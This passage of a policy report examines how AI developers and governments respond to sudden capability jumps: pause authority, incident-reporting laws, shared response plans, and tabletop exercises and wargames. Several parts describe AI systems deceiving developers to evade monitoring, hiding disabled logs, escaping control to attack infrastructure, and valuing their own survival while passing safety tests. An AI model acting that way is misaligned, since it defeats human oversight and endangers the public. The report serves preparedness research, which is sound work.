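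The authority to order a pause is also of little use if the chief executive can in effect cancel the order by replacing the head of safety. Requiring the board's consent to remove the head of safety during a pause would prevent this. The head of safety also needs protection after a false alarm, since somebody who loses a bonus over one mistaken pause will hesitate before ordering another.

Reorganisations can have a similar effect without any dispute. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the Preparedness team the power to request the fast track. The Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, a company should name a successor for each emergency power before it changes the team that holds it.

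### What the law requires

Companies had few rules of their own for warning governments before the new laws arrived. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published companies' answers to a safety survey. The institute had asked whether they had a written rule to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they did not plan to release it. A government would want to know about such a result after a capability jump. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such rule, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said its policy required it to tell a regulator. These answers are self-reported, and Zhipu's gives no evidence of how its rule works.

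SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

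The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions closely but kept a much shorter deadline of 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property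 or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach under the Code even if nobody is hurt, whereas in California it counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

| Law | Event that starts the clock | Deadline | Seven break-ins in a test, no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not reportable as an incident |
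| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Not reportable as an incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not reportable as an incident |

A capability jump without harm therefore falls outside all three sets of incident rules. The checkpoint has injured nobody, and it broke into simulated systems because testers asked it to. California's fourth category might well apply if the transcripts showed that the checkpoint had also disabled the testers' logging and hidden the fact, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the developer. Lawyers could still dispute whether the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

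A government might learn of the jump more slowly through other reporting duties. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. If the jump came just after one summary, the office might not hear of it for three months. If capability doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 by then.

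In the EU, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the training-compute threshold above which the law presumes systemic risk, or of learning that it will. They may have to do this before release, but because the threshold measures only training compute, a capability jump from a better training method doesn't require a new notice. Signatories of the Code also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model when they put it on the market, and must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

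That last duty could matter in the break-in example, where the model already on sale completed three break-ins in Saturday's retest, up from one. If the developer's case for releasing that model assumed it could complete only one, the developer may now owe the AI Office an update about it, even though the reporting duty still doesn't cover the far more capable checkpoint.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, shows how one developer applies them. Its process for severe risks covers models released to the public. It covers models used only inside the company in some cases, and then only for the risk that they evade oversight. An unreleased model that suddenly became much better at hacking would fall under the voluntary Preparedness Framework instead. When something goes wrong, staff first decide whether it qualifies as a safety incident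 and how severe it is, then investigate and analyse whether the law requires a report. That order is reasonable, but a 72-hour deadline leaves little time for it. A protocol should name the person who decides that the 72 hours have begun, and have that person prepare a first report before the investigation ends.

A developer can close the larger gap by setting its own rule, such as telling a government testing body within 24 hours of any result that meets a trigger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework closes part of this gap. Under it, the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model has reached a dangerous capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Because the test depends on capability, it can be met before anyone is hurt, but the framework sets no deadline, so the company decides when to share.

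### Exchanging plans beforehand

Even a well-informed government can't respond well if it doesn't know what everyone else plans to do. Suppose three developers meet their triggers in the same month, and each plan names the same outside tester to repeat the measurements. If each evaluation takes two weeks and the tester can do only one at a time, the third developer could wait six weeks for a result. Each plan looks sound by itself, so someone has to read all three together to notice the problem.

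Mengesha argues that developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments should share their if-then plans with each other before a crisis. Existing policies mostly disclose triggers, but he wants organisations to also disclose how they would turn a warning into a decision, because others have to plan around that decision. Without this, they will have their most important conversations for the first time during the emergency.

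Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. Mengesha attributes this to uncertainty about what others will do, since players who doubt that the rest will contribute enough see little point in contributing. The analogy partly supports sharing plans. Seeing a rival's plan reduces doubt about how the rival will respond, but it does not show how much capability is too much.

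He proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file the thresholds at which it would act, the actions it would take and the resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the filings and point out gaps and conflicts, such as the overbooked tester. Rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power could discourage empty promises. So could bonds that organisations would lose if they failed to act when their threshold was met. Such a bond works like the bet in Schelling's example, provided somebody can verify that the threshold was met.

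The registry would also supply information that companies need to carry out some existing commitments. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' level of risk reduction, and to delay its own work until it can. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether this condition is met. Filed plans would help, although a plan to install safeguards does not prove that they work.

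The need for secrecy is a serious objection to disclosing these plans. An attacker could learn from a detailed plan which alarm would shut down a company's research, or a foreign government could learn how long a rival expects to pause. Companies also like to keep their options open when they negotiate with regulators. Mengesha proposes tiered access, in which scenarios are widely available and filings are restricted to the authority and the organisations that need them. This would protect the details, but a promise does not influence rivals who cannot see it, so the registry would have to show them at least the trigger and the general response.

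Mengesha does not address competition law, which may be the harder problem for exchanges between companies. Antitrust authorities worry when rivals share their future commercial plans or agree to limit what they sell. "If our model passes this test, we will delay its release by two months" is a safety commitment, but a competitor can also learn from it when they will have the market to themselves. A joint promise to pause is riskier still, because it is an agreement to hold back products, whatever the motive.

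The antitrust risk depends on what companies share and with whom. A company that files its plan separately with a public authority makes no agreement with a rival. The authority could keep release dates and prices to itself and pass on only technical triggers, emergency contacts and the kinds of help each company would need. That would be enough to identify a tester that more companies are relying on than it can serve. Coordinated pauses would need clearer permission, through guidance from the competition authorities or a law that exempts them. Companies would need that permission before an emergency, because an antitrust lawyer consulted during one will probably advise them not to call their competitors.

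## How a tabletop exercise tests a protocol

Developers and governments can find gaps in an escalation path before an emergency by having the people named in it try it out on a fictional event. Emergency managers and computer security teams have long done this, and two American guides set out the usual method. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), from the US disaster agency FEMA, covers exercises for any hazard and any number of organisations. The government invited comments on the programme's paperwork in June 2026, in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), from the US standards institute NIST, covers computer failures and break-ins at a single organisation.

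### What each type of exercise can test

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through the response without moving equipment or switching anything off, while in drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises they carry out at least part of it. The types below follow FEMA's categories, with examples for an AI company.

| Type | What people do | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss their decisions as a scenario unfolds | Whether executives agree that a result meets the trigger |
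| Game, or wargame | Make moves under set rules, often in opposing teams | How a rival might respond to an announced pause |
| Drill | Carry out one task | Whether a deputy answers the phone on a Friday night |
| Functional exercise | Do their jobs in real time, with most resources simulated | Whether the safety, security and legal teams can keep working from the same facts |
| Full-scale exercise | Carry out the whole response with real staff and equipment | Whether the company can stop a training run, secure the weights and start again |

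In a wargame, the players' choices change what happens next. If one team pauses training, for example, the team playing its rival can speed up. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator usually delivers the next piece of news whatever the players have decided. A wargame is therefore better for exploring strategy, while a tabletop is better for checking a particular plan, because the organisers can make sure that the players reach every part of it.

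NIST reserves the word "test" for checks on equipment, such as cutting the power to a system or measuring whether a chain of phone calls reaches everyone in time. A tabletop exercise can't check equipment. When a player says "we cut the model's internet access", the discussion moves on, even if the real switch is broken or takes two hours to work. OpenAI says its tool for stopping research jobs takes effect within 35 seconds, but only a technical test can confirm that.

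A tabletop also cannot show whether people are reachable, since they are all in the room. The previous section assumed that each senior person had an 80% chance of answering within an hour. A company could check this by calling its deputies without warning. If they answered 16 of 20 calls within the hour, the estimate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If three deputies can each act alone and their availability is independent, even a 56% chance for each gives a 92% chance of reaching at least one.

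### Why discussion suits capability jumps

Capability jumps are hard to rehearse except through a tabletop exercise. No company can produce one on request, and none has been through enough to learn by trial and error. Stopping a large training run for practice would leave expensive computers idle and delay the model. Stopping a small run costs little and can show whether the shutdown procedure works, but nobody would be under pressure to keep the run going. A tabletop exercise takes about ten people one afternoon, plus planning time.

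Discussion can also expose the faults a response protocol is most likely to have. An engineer can stop a training job quickly, but much more can go wrong while people decide whether the score counts, who may give the order, and whether a company that promised to stop still wants to. Two executives may interpret the same sentence of the plan differently, and neither will notice until they have to apply it to a case.

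Incentives are harder to reproduce. A head of product who would fight a real pause may accept a fictional one because she loses nothing by it. A failure in an exercise is therefore more informative than a success. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of containing a serious fault, an exercise exposes such a fault 60% of the time, and a sound plan appears to fail 10% of the time because the scenario was confusing. If the plan fails in the exercise, the probability of a fault rises to 86%, but if it succeeds, the probability falls only to 31%.

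### From objectives to after-action report

Planners start by setting objectives, which FEMA says should be specific, measurable and time-limited. In its example, a city's staff must use the city's notification system to issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. For a capability jump, an objective might be for the players to identify someone with the authority to suspend training and get a decision from that person within 30 minutes of seeing the score.

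The planners should write the scenario only after they have set the objectives. If they start with an exciting story, they may find that it never reaches the part of the plan that worries them. An exercise for a response protocol should answer at least these questions:

- Do the players agree that the evidence meets the trigger?
- Who gives the order if the usual person is away?
- Do they still follow the plan when a rival is close behind or ahead?
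- When do they tell the government, and how much?
- What evidence would let them restart, and who has to accept it?

NIST recommends a short scenario because players tend to spend their time finding fault with a long one. AI researchers may be especially prone to this, since they know many ways a test can go wrong. The facilitator has to cut short arguments about whether the scenario is realistic, but not arguments about whether the fictional result meets the trigger, which are the purpose of the exercise.

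NIST estimates that planning takes at least a month, or three months for a complex exercise. Models can improve considerably in that time, so the planners should set the fictional score relative to the trigger in force on the day of the exercise. Otherwise the scenario may use a score that the players' current model has already passed.

Players normally act in their own jobs during the exercise. The planners usually don't play, because they know what is coming. NIST suggests that senior managers and operational staff first hold separate exercises, then a joint one to check how they work together. For a capability jump, the joint session matters most, because the evaluators understand the score and the executives have the power to act on it. However, a junior evaluator is also least likely to contradict the chief executive in that session. FEMA advises encouraging everyone to contribute and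 reminding them that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment. Having players write down their answers before anyone speaks would also help.

The facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion on the objectives, while observers record what the players decide and when. FEMA gives its observers a guide that lists the actions the plan requires, so that they can compare these with what the players did. The organisers need to write this guide before the exercise. Otherwise the observers will note whatever was most dramatic and may miss omissions, such as a failure to tell the board.

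Injects need as much care as the scenario. For each inject, NIST specifies a delivery time, a recipient, a sender, a means of delivery such as a phone call or email, and the exact wording. Its example is a message that a vehicle carrying backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. NIST describes this format for functional exercises, but it works equally well for tabletops. The organisers should also write down what they expect the players to do and keep a few spare injects in case the discussion stalls. FEMA wants every exercise message clearly marked as part of an exercise. At an AI company, an unmarked email about an escaped model could reach a journalist, or staff who would act on it.

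As soon as play ends, the players hold a debrief, often called a hotwash, about what went well and what needs to change. The organisers then write the after-action report. They look for the underlying cause of each problem by repeatedly asking why. For example, if nobody could reach the deputy, the contact list may have been out of date, perhaps because nobody tells the safety team when people leave the company. Correcting the list solves the problem only until someone else leaves, so the organisers should also make sure the safety team is told about departures. At a further meeting, the participants agree on the corrections and give each one an owner and a deadline. FEMA recommends tracking corrections until they are complete. Otherwise, the next exercise may well reveal the same faults.

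### A worked example

The developer in the break-in example holds a three-hour exercise. Its plan still has the original wording, which sets the trigger at five completed break-ins and requires an outside test before any restart. The plan now also requires the developer to tell a government testing body within 24 hours of any result that meets the trigger.

The eight players are the chief executive, a member of the board's safety committee, the general counsel, and the heads of evaluation, security, training, product and government relations. The head of safety sits with the observers because she is on a plane in the scenario.

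The facilitator begins by announcing that a checkpoint completed seven break-ins at 18:40 on Friday, compared with a forecast of two. The facilitator then introduces four new developments, called injects. The times to decision are invented and measure minutes of discussion in the room.

| Time in the story | Inject | Decision it forces | Time to decision | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
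| Friday, 19:00 | An engineer reports that three of the seven successes may have relied on a password that someone left in the test network | Is the trigger met? | 34 minutes | A doubtful success counts until someone shows that it was invalid |
| Friday, 19:45 | The head of safety is in the air until morning, and her deputy left the company last month | Who can stop the run? | 11 minutes | Three deputies, listed by post; if none answers within 30 minutes, the engineer on duty stops the run |
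| Saturday, 15:00 | The government testing body phones about a rumour of unusual results | What do they tell it, and when? | 22 minutes | The 24 hours start with the first score that meets the trigger, even if it is in dispute |
| Sunday, 16:00 | The outside tester cannot start for 12 days, and a rival will release a similar model on Monday | Do they wait? | 18 minutes | A second tester on contract; only the board committee can change the restart condition, in writing |

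The planners deliberately made three of the checkpoint's seven successes doubtful. Two would have left five valid successes, enough to meet the trigger, but three leave only four. Before the discussion, the facilitator has all eight players write down whether the trigger is met. Five write yes and three write no, so in a real event the outcome would have depended on who was on duty. The head of evaluation argues that the score is four, which is below the threshold of five. The head of security replies that the plan refers only to what the checkpoint completed, and it completed seven. They eventually agree to treat the trigger as met, but a real checkpoint would have had internet access while they argued.

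The next decision is quicker because everyone agrees that somebody should act, but they disagree about who. The chief executive assumes that he can give the order. The head of security believes that his own team may disconnect any system it considers dangerous, and the head of training would want to hear from the head of safety before stopping anything. The observers record a dispute over authority. The players settle on the chief executive, which works this time, but he might be unreachable on a plane next time, and he has more reason than most to keep the run going.

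On Saturday, the general counsel says that the 24 hours have not begun, because nobody has confirmed the result. On that reading, the company could delay its notice for as long as it delayed the repeat test. If the 24 hours began with the score, the players have until 18:40, three hours and forty minutes after the phone call. They decide to say only that testing is under way and to give details on Monday. The observers record this as a departure from the plan, although the plan was ambiguous enough to make the counsel's reading defensible. The developer then specifies when the 24 hours begin and prepares a half-page notice that the head of government relations can send while some facts are still missing.

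Sunday's news leads to the most serious departure from the plan. The head of product suggests that the company's own staff repeat the test overnight and restart training on Monday. Six players agree, and the board member says nothing until the facilitator asks for her view. Within 18 minutes, the group has dropped the outside test from a plan it accepted at the start of the afternoon. A second tester who can start within three days would remove the best excuse for doing this, but managers would still be tempted, so the developer also takes away their control over the restart condition.

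One observer notes that in three hours nobody asked whether anyone had saved the checkpoint's logs, a problem the planners had not been looking for.

The after-action report assigns every correction an owner and a deadline. The head of security has until Friday to publish the new list of deputies, and will then call the deputies without warning over the following month. The general counsel has two weeks to draft the notice. Signing a contract with a second tester will take six weeks, and until then the board knows that a pause could last at least 12 days because no tester is available.

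The 34 minutes spent on the first inject is a poor predictor of how long a real response would take. In a real event, the players would first have to find each other, although fear might also make them decide faster. The figure is more useful for comparison with the next exercise, which needs a different scenario or the players will remember the right answers. Even then, a faster decision could come from practice as well as from the better rule.

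### Written scenarios and simulated players

A three-hour exercise follows one path through a plan. Eight complications that may or may not occur, such as an absent executive or a disputed score, can combine in 256 ways (2⁸). Methods that take less time and effort can cover more of these combinations.

In a written scenario test, each decision-maker receives the same page of facts and writes down, alone, what they would do, whom they would call, and by when. The organisers compare the answers with the plan and with each other. This is a good way to find disagreements about a trigger, because nobody can defer to the chief executive. The organisers can easily run a dozen versions that differ in one fact, such as the number of doubtful successes, to find the point at which people's decisions change. The registry that Mengesha proposes would apply a similar method to whole organisations. The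 drawbacks are that participants have time to look up the plan and copy the correct answer, and that they don't have to deal with a colleague who refuses to cooperate.

Language models can also play the roles. The organisers give each simulated player a job, a copy of the plan and some private information, and a program delivers the injects. The organisers can then run all 256 combinations overnight and look for cases where nobody has the authority to act or two instructions conflict. A person can check each case against the plan's text, so it doesn't matter much whether the simulated players behaved realistically.

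Simulating the staff with an AI model gives much weaker evidence about what the real staff would do. A simulated head of product has no bonus at stake, and the simulation leaves out working relationships, such as two executives who no longer speak to each other. Running the simulation 500 times does not solve this, because copies of one model are likely to share the same tendencies and blind spots. The organisers should use simulations to find promising scenarios and then run the best ones with the real decision-makers. They should also keep the transcripts out of future training data, because a later model trained on them might learn what score would trigger a pause.

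### What companies have promised to rehearse

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included "safety drills" to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" and work out the right default responses to foreseeable scenarios. OpenAI used "drill" more broadly than FEMA does, and a tabletop would have fitted its description. The framework also mentioned testing the response against the pressures of OpenAI's business and culture, and the players in the worked example failed under that kind of pressure on Sunday.

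The Safety Advisory Group was to call for these drills, at a recommended minimum of once a year, and the Preparedness team was to manage them. But the company's leadership had the final say by default, as on other decisions under the framework, so leaders could turn down a drill that would test their own conduct. A year is also long enough for a company to replace its triggers, its safeguards and several of the people involved.

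In version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, Anthropic made a more specific promise to develop internal procedures for three kinds of incident: a training pause because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in released models. It also promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised to warn internal stakeholders that training pauses might happen. This is sensible because a head of product who has planned for a pause has less reason to fight it.

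The clause did not specify how often to hold exercises or what type to hold, so a single discussion could arguably have satisfied it. It also did not require Anthropic to publish the findings. The policy provided for an outside review of the company's main procedural commitments about once a year. A reviewer could have checked whether the exercises took place, but the review covered only compliance with the procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

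Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no such clause, though the company may still hold exercises under an internal procedure. NIST advises organisations to repeat tabletop exercises at regular intervals and after they update a plan or reorganise. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it in April and July, so on that advice it would have had reason to hold three exercises in six months.

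## What AI exercises have found and how far to trust them

Most published AI exercises have not tested a response protocol. Their organisers described a fictional crisis to officials or researchers and asked what they would do, usually without giving them a plan to follow. Such exercises can show what people would want in a crisis, but not whether a particular trigger, deadline or stop order works. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to rehearse their emergency procedures, but no frontier developer appears to have published an after-action report on a rehearsal.

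The clearest test of an actual plan came from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks in the United States. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two 2024 exercises on how companies and governments should work together after a security incident involving an AI system. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook, so they could find any missing or unworkable steps before CISA finalized it.

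CISA lists the aims of the exercises but not the faults the players found, so outsiders can't tell how much the draft playbook improved. A playbook for sharing information also covers only part of the response to a capability jump. It can help a developer decide whom to call after a break-in, but not whether to stop training a model that has just done far better than expected on a test.

### Crisis meetings for governments

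The policy research organisation RAND runs what is probably the largest series of AI exercises. Its "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Ten to sixteen players spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, an expert briefs the players, and they discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared. Halfway through, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Players don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

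*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario that begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and are taking over factories.

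Before that news arrived, the players struggled to choose a response because their options were mutually exclusive. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving on Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and hardening military communications.

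The players also wanted a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and believed the government had none. They doubted that the government could even switch off particular machines, because private companies build and run them and many come from abroad.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the RAND scenario that comes closest to a capability jump. US intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The players had to judge whether the claim was true, and their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted aggressive action that would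 bypass normal government procedures. Those more worried about AI's danger to humanity leaned towards an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its lead.

All the players in a run faced the same events, so much of this disagreement came from beliefs they already held. A protocol can't settle those beliefs, but it can specify who will check a company's claim and what the government will do in the meantime.

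*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a later scenario. The 119 players faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus that had escaped by accident, while states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's Rich Girven listed Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series, among those that later after-action reports would cover.

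RAND's European branch, working with the UK's AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials at each session played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly funded its developer. In the second half, a competitor let anyone download an equally capable model with few safety limits. The government then lost the leverage it had held over a single company.

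The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting the government had backed the wrong company. Of the published exercises, this one best supports setting triggers beforehand, because the players were senior officials and the same difficulty came up in all three countries.

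Two other events in spring 2025 covered similar topics. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a symposium in Washington where players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese AGI. One player, Peter Huang, remarked that no plan or manual existed for such a situation, and that writing one to cover every threat seemed impossible. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* uses the day's discussion to explore possible futures. It calls its findings preliminary but still urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

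### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising follows a race over many years, whereas RAND's exercises examine a single crisis. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Four teams usually represent the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, openly or in secret, and decides how to spend its research effort. All the teams commit before seeing the others' choices, and a facilitator then works out what happens, partly by rolling dice. The race ends with "radically transformative AI", a technology as consequential as farming or the steam engine.

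Governments usually fell behind. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were close to the final technology. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players in a few games agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement.

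In almost all the games, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final technology whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to. In some games, the players agreed to pause before anyone had the technology, and those games often ended better. This pattern fits Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't draw that connection. They also suspect that the early pauses were less realistic than the rest of the play.

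The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its exercises on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI systems help to build their own successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon simulation with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented all of AI safety. Adler played the AI, which became more capable over each 30-minute round, representing a few months. Dice rolls gave it values that were not evil but put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler points out that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

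Another player has described two games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. The player thinks this was because the United States had more computing power and more allies. China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would lose the race. But when China proposed the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't want one.

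In the second game, the American laboratories' safety tests also failed to reveal that the AI was seeking power. The laboratories tested mainly for obvious misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. A protocol triggered by the results of those tests would never have started.

A more conventional war game took place at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington on 22 July 2026. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game*, US lawmakers had to defend ports, railways and airports against AI-driven attacks from China during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* appears to describe the same game. The two sides placed tokens on ten targets, five traditional and five connected with AI, such as the manipulation of sensors. The American team spread its defences across both kinds. The attackers concentrated on West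 Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and planes kept running. The result concerns how to distribute defences against a known enemy, which is a different problem from deciding how to respond to an unexpectedly capable model.

| Exercise | Players | Runs described | Situation | Plan being tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, second exercise | AI companies and infrastructure operators | 1 | Security incident involving AI | Draft playbook |
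| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 50 officials and analysts | 4 | Cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | None |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 10 to 16 in the usual format | 6 | A company claims to have AGI | None |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 119 officials and specialists | 10 | Pandemic from an AI-made virus | None |
| RAND Europe, AISI and Mila | 15 to 20 senior officials per session | 3 | Criminals misuse a state-backed model | None |
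| Institute for Security and Technology | Symposium participants | 1 | Possible loss of control at a laboratory | None |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 per game | 43 | Race to transformative AI | None |
| AI Futures Project | About a dozen in Adler's game | 3 | Superhuman AI within months | None |
| CSIS | US lawmakers | 1 | AI-driven attacks in a Taiwan crisis | None |

### Findings that recur and findings that don't

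The most consistent finding is that governments depend on developers for information. The European officials could not check the developer's account of FlowGPT. In Two Moonshots, the players needed to know whether a company really had AGI, and in Robot Insurgency, players noted that most people able to analyse a rogue model worked for private laboratories. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are consistent with this finding. A government's protocol should therefore state what a developer must hand over and how soon, since officials are unlikely to obtain it just by asking during the emergency.

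Late agreement is nearly as common, although its causes vary. The Europeans had no threshold for acting, and the players in Robot Insurgency had not identified the culprit. In Intelligence Rising, rival governments often left serious negotiations until the last turn and then ran out of time. A trigger agreed in advance would have helped the Europeans most. It would have given the players in Robot Insurgency a reason to start the steps that did not depend on knowing the culprit, but they would still have had to work out who it was.

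In RAND's exercises, doubts about authority differed from those in the previous section's worked example. Players mostly knew whom they were advising, but they were less sure that anyone had the means to carry out the president's order, for instance by shutting down thousands of robots that were privately owned and controlled.

Competition made caution harder in Intelligence Rising and for many players of Two Moonshots, but both scenarios begin with a race, so this finding is weaker than its frequency suggests. The other problems also recur, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the organisers had worked independently. Four of the nine entries in the table are based on RAND's method, and Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercises both draw players from people already concerned about AI risk.

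Other findings clearly depend on the scenario. Players asked for biological surveillance when they faced a virus, and for quick attribution when they faced an anonymous attack. In Intelligence Rising, the simulated Chinese government usually took safety at least as seriously as the American one. But most of the players came from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators noticed that they were more comfortable playing Western leaders. The result may therefore reflect what educated Westerners believe about China more than what Beijing would do.

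The two AI Futures games support the same point about governments in general, since the pause worked when the cautious government was the stronger one and failed when it was the weaker one. Even this comparison is loose, because the AI's goals depended partly on chance and the players could have chosen differently. One organiser thought China could have played the second game more boldly. An earlier start might have helped too, as the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence.

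### Whether exercises improve a real response

To show that an exercise improves a real response, someone would have to compare how people perform after it with how they would have performed without it. Organisers have mostly recorded what players said. After the Robot Insurgency runs, RAND's analysts searched their notes for the questions that decisions depended on and the capabilities and playbooks that players wanted. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it doesn't measure any group's speed or accuracy, and nobody tested the players again six months later.

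There is some evidence that exercises change players' minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large shifts in what players believed about AI, but they describe these as impressions from conversations during and just after the games. They mention a separate study with surveys and interviews. In RAND's information warfare exercises in the 1990s, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996, *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*) found that players took the weaknesses of computer networks far more seriously the more they learned about and debated them. The researchers also acknowledged that the problem was still hypothetical, since commercial developers might protect the networks well enough.

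Exercises can change participants' beliefs without making them more accurate. People who spend an afternoon responding to an imaginary attack will probably think such attacks are more likely afterwards, whether or not they are. Confidence can also rise more than ability. Suppose a team correctly believes it has a 50% chance of notifying a regulator on time. After an exercise, it believes the chance is 80%, but the true figure has risen only to 55%. The team has become slightly better but is now very overconfident. A questionnaire about confidence at the end of the session would show a large improvement, and the managers might cancel the next exercise because the team seems ready.

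Measuring performance takes more work. Researchers could randomly assign half of the teams in a study to an exercise, then give every team an unannounced test, such as a written scenario in which the correct notification deadline is known. If the exercise raised the success rate from 50% to 70%, which would be a large effect, the researchers would need about 93 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. There are far fewer than 186 frontier developers, so the study would have to use small teams of staff or students, who would not be under the same pressure as a chief executive with a product to release.

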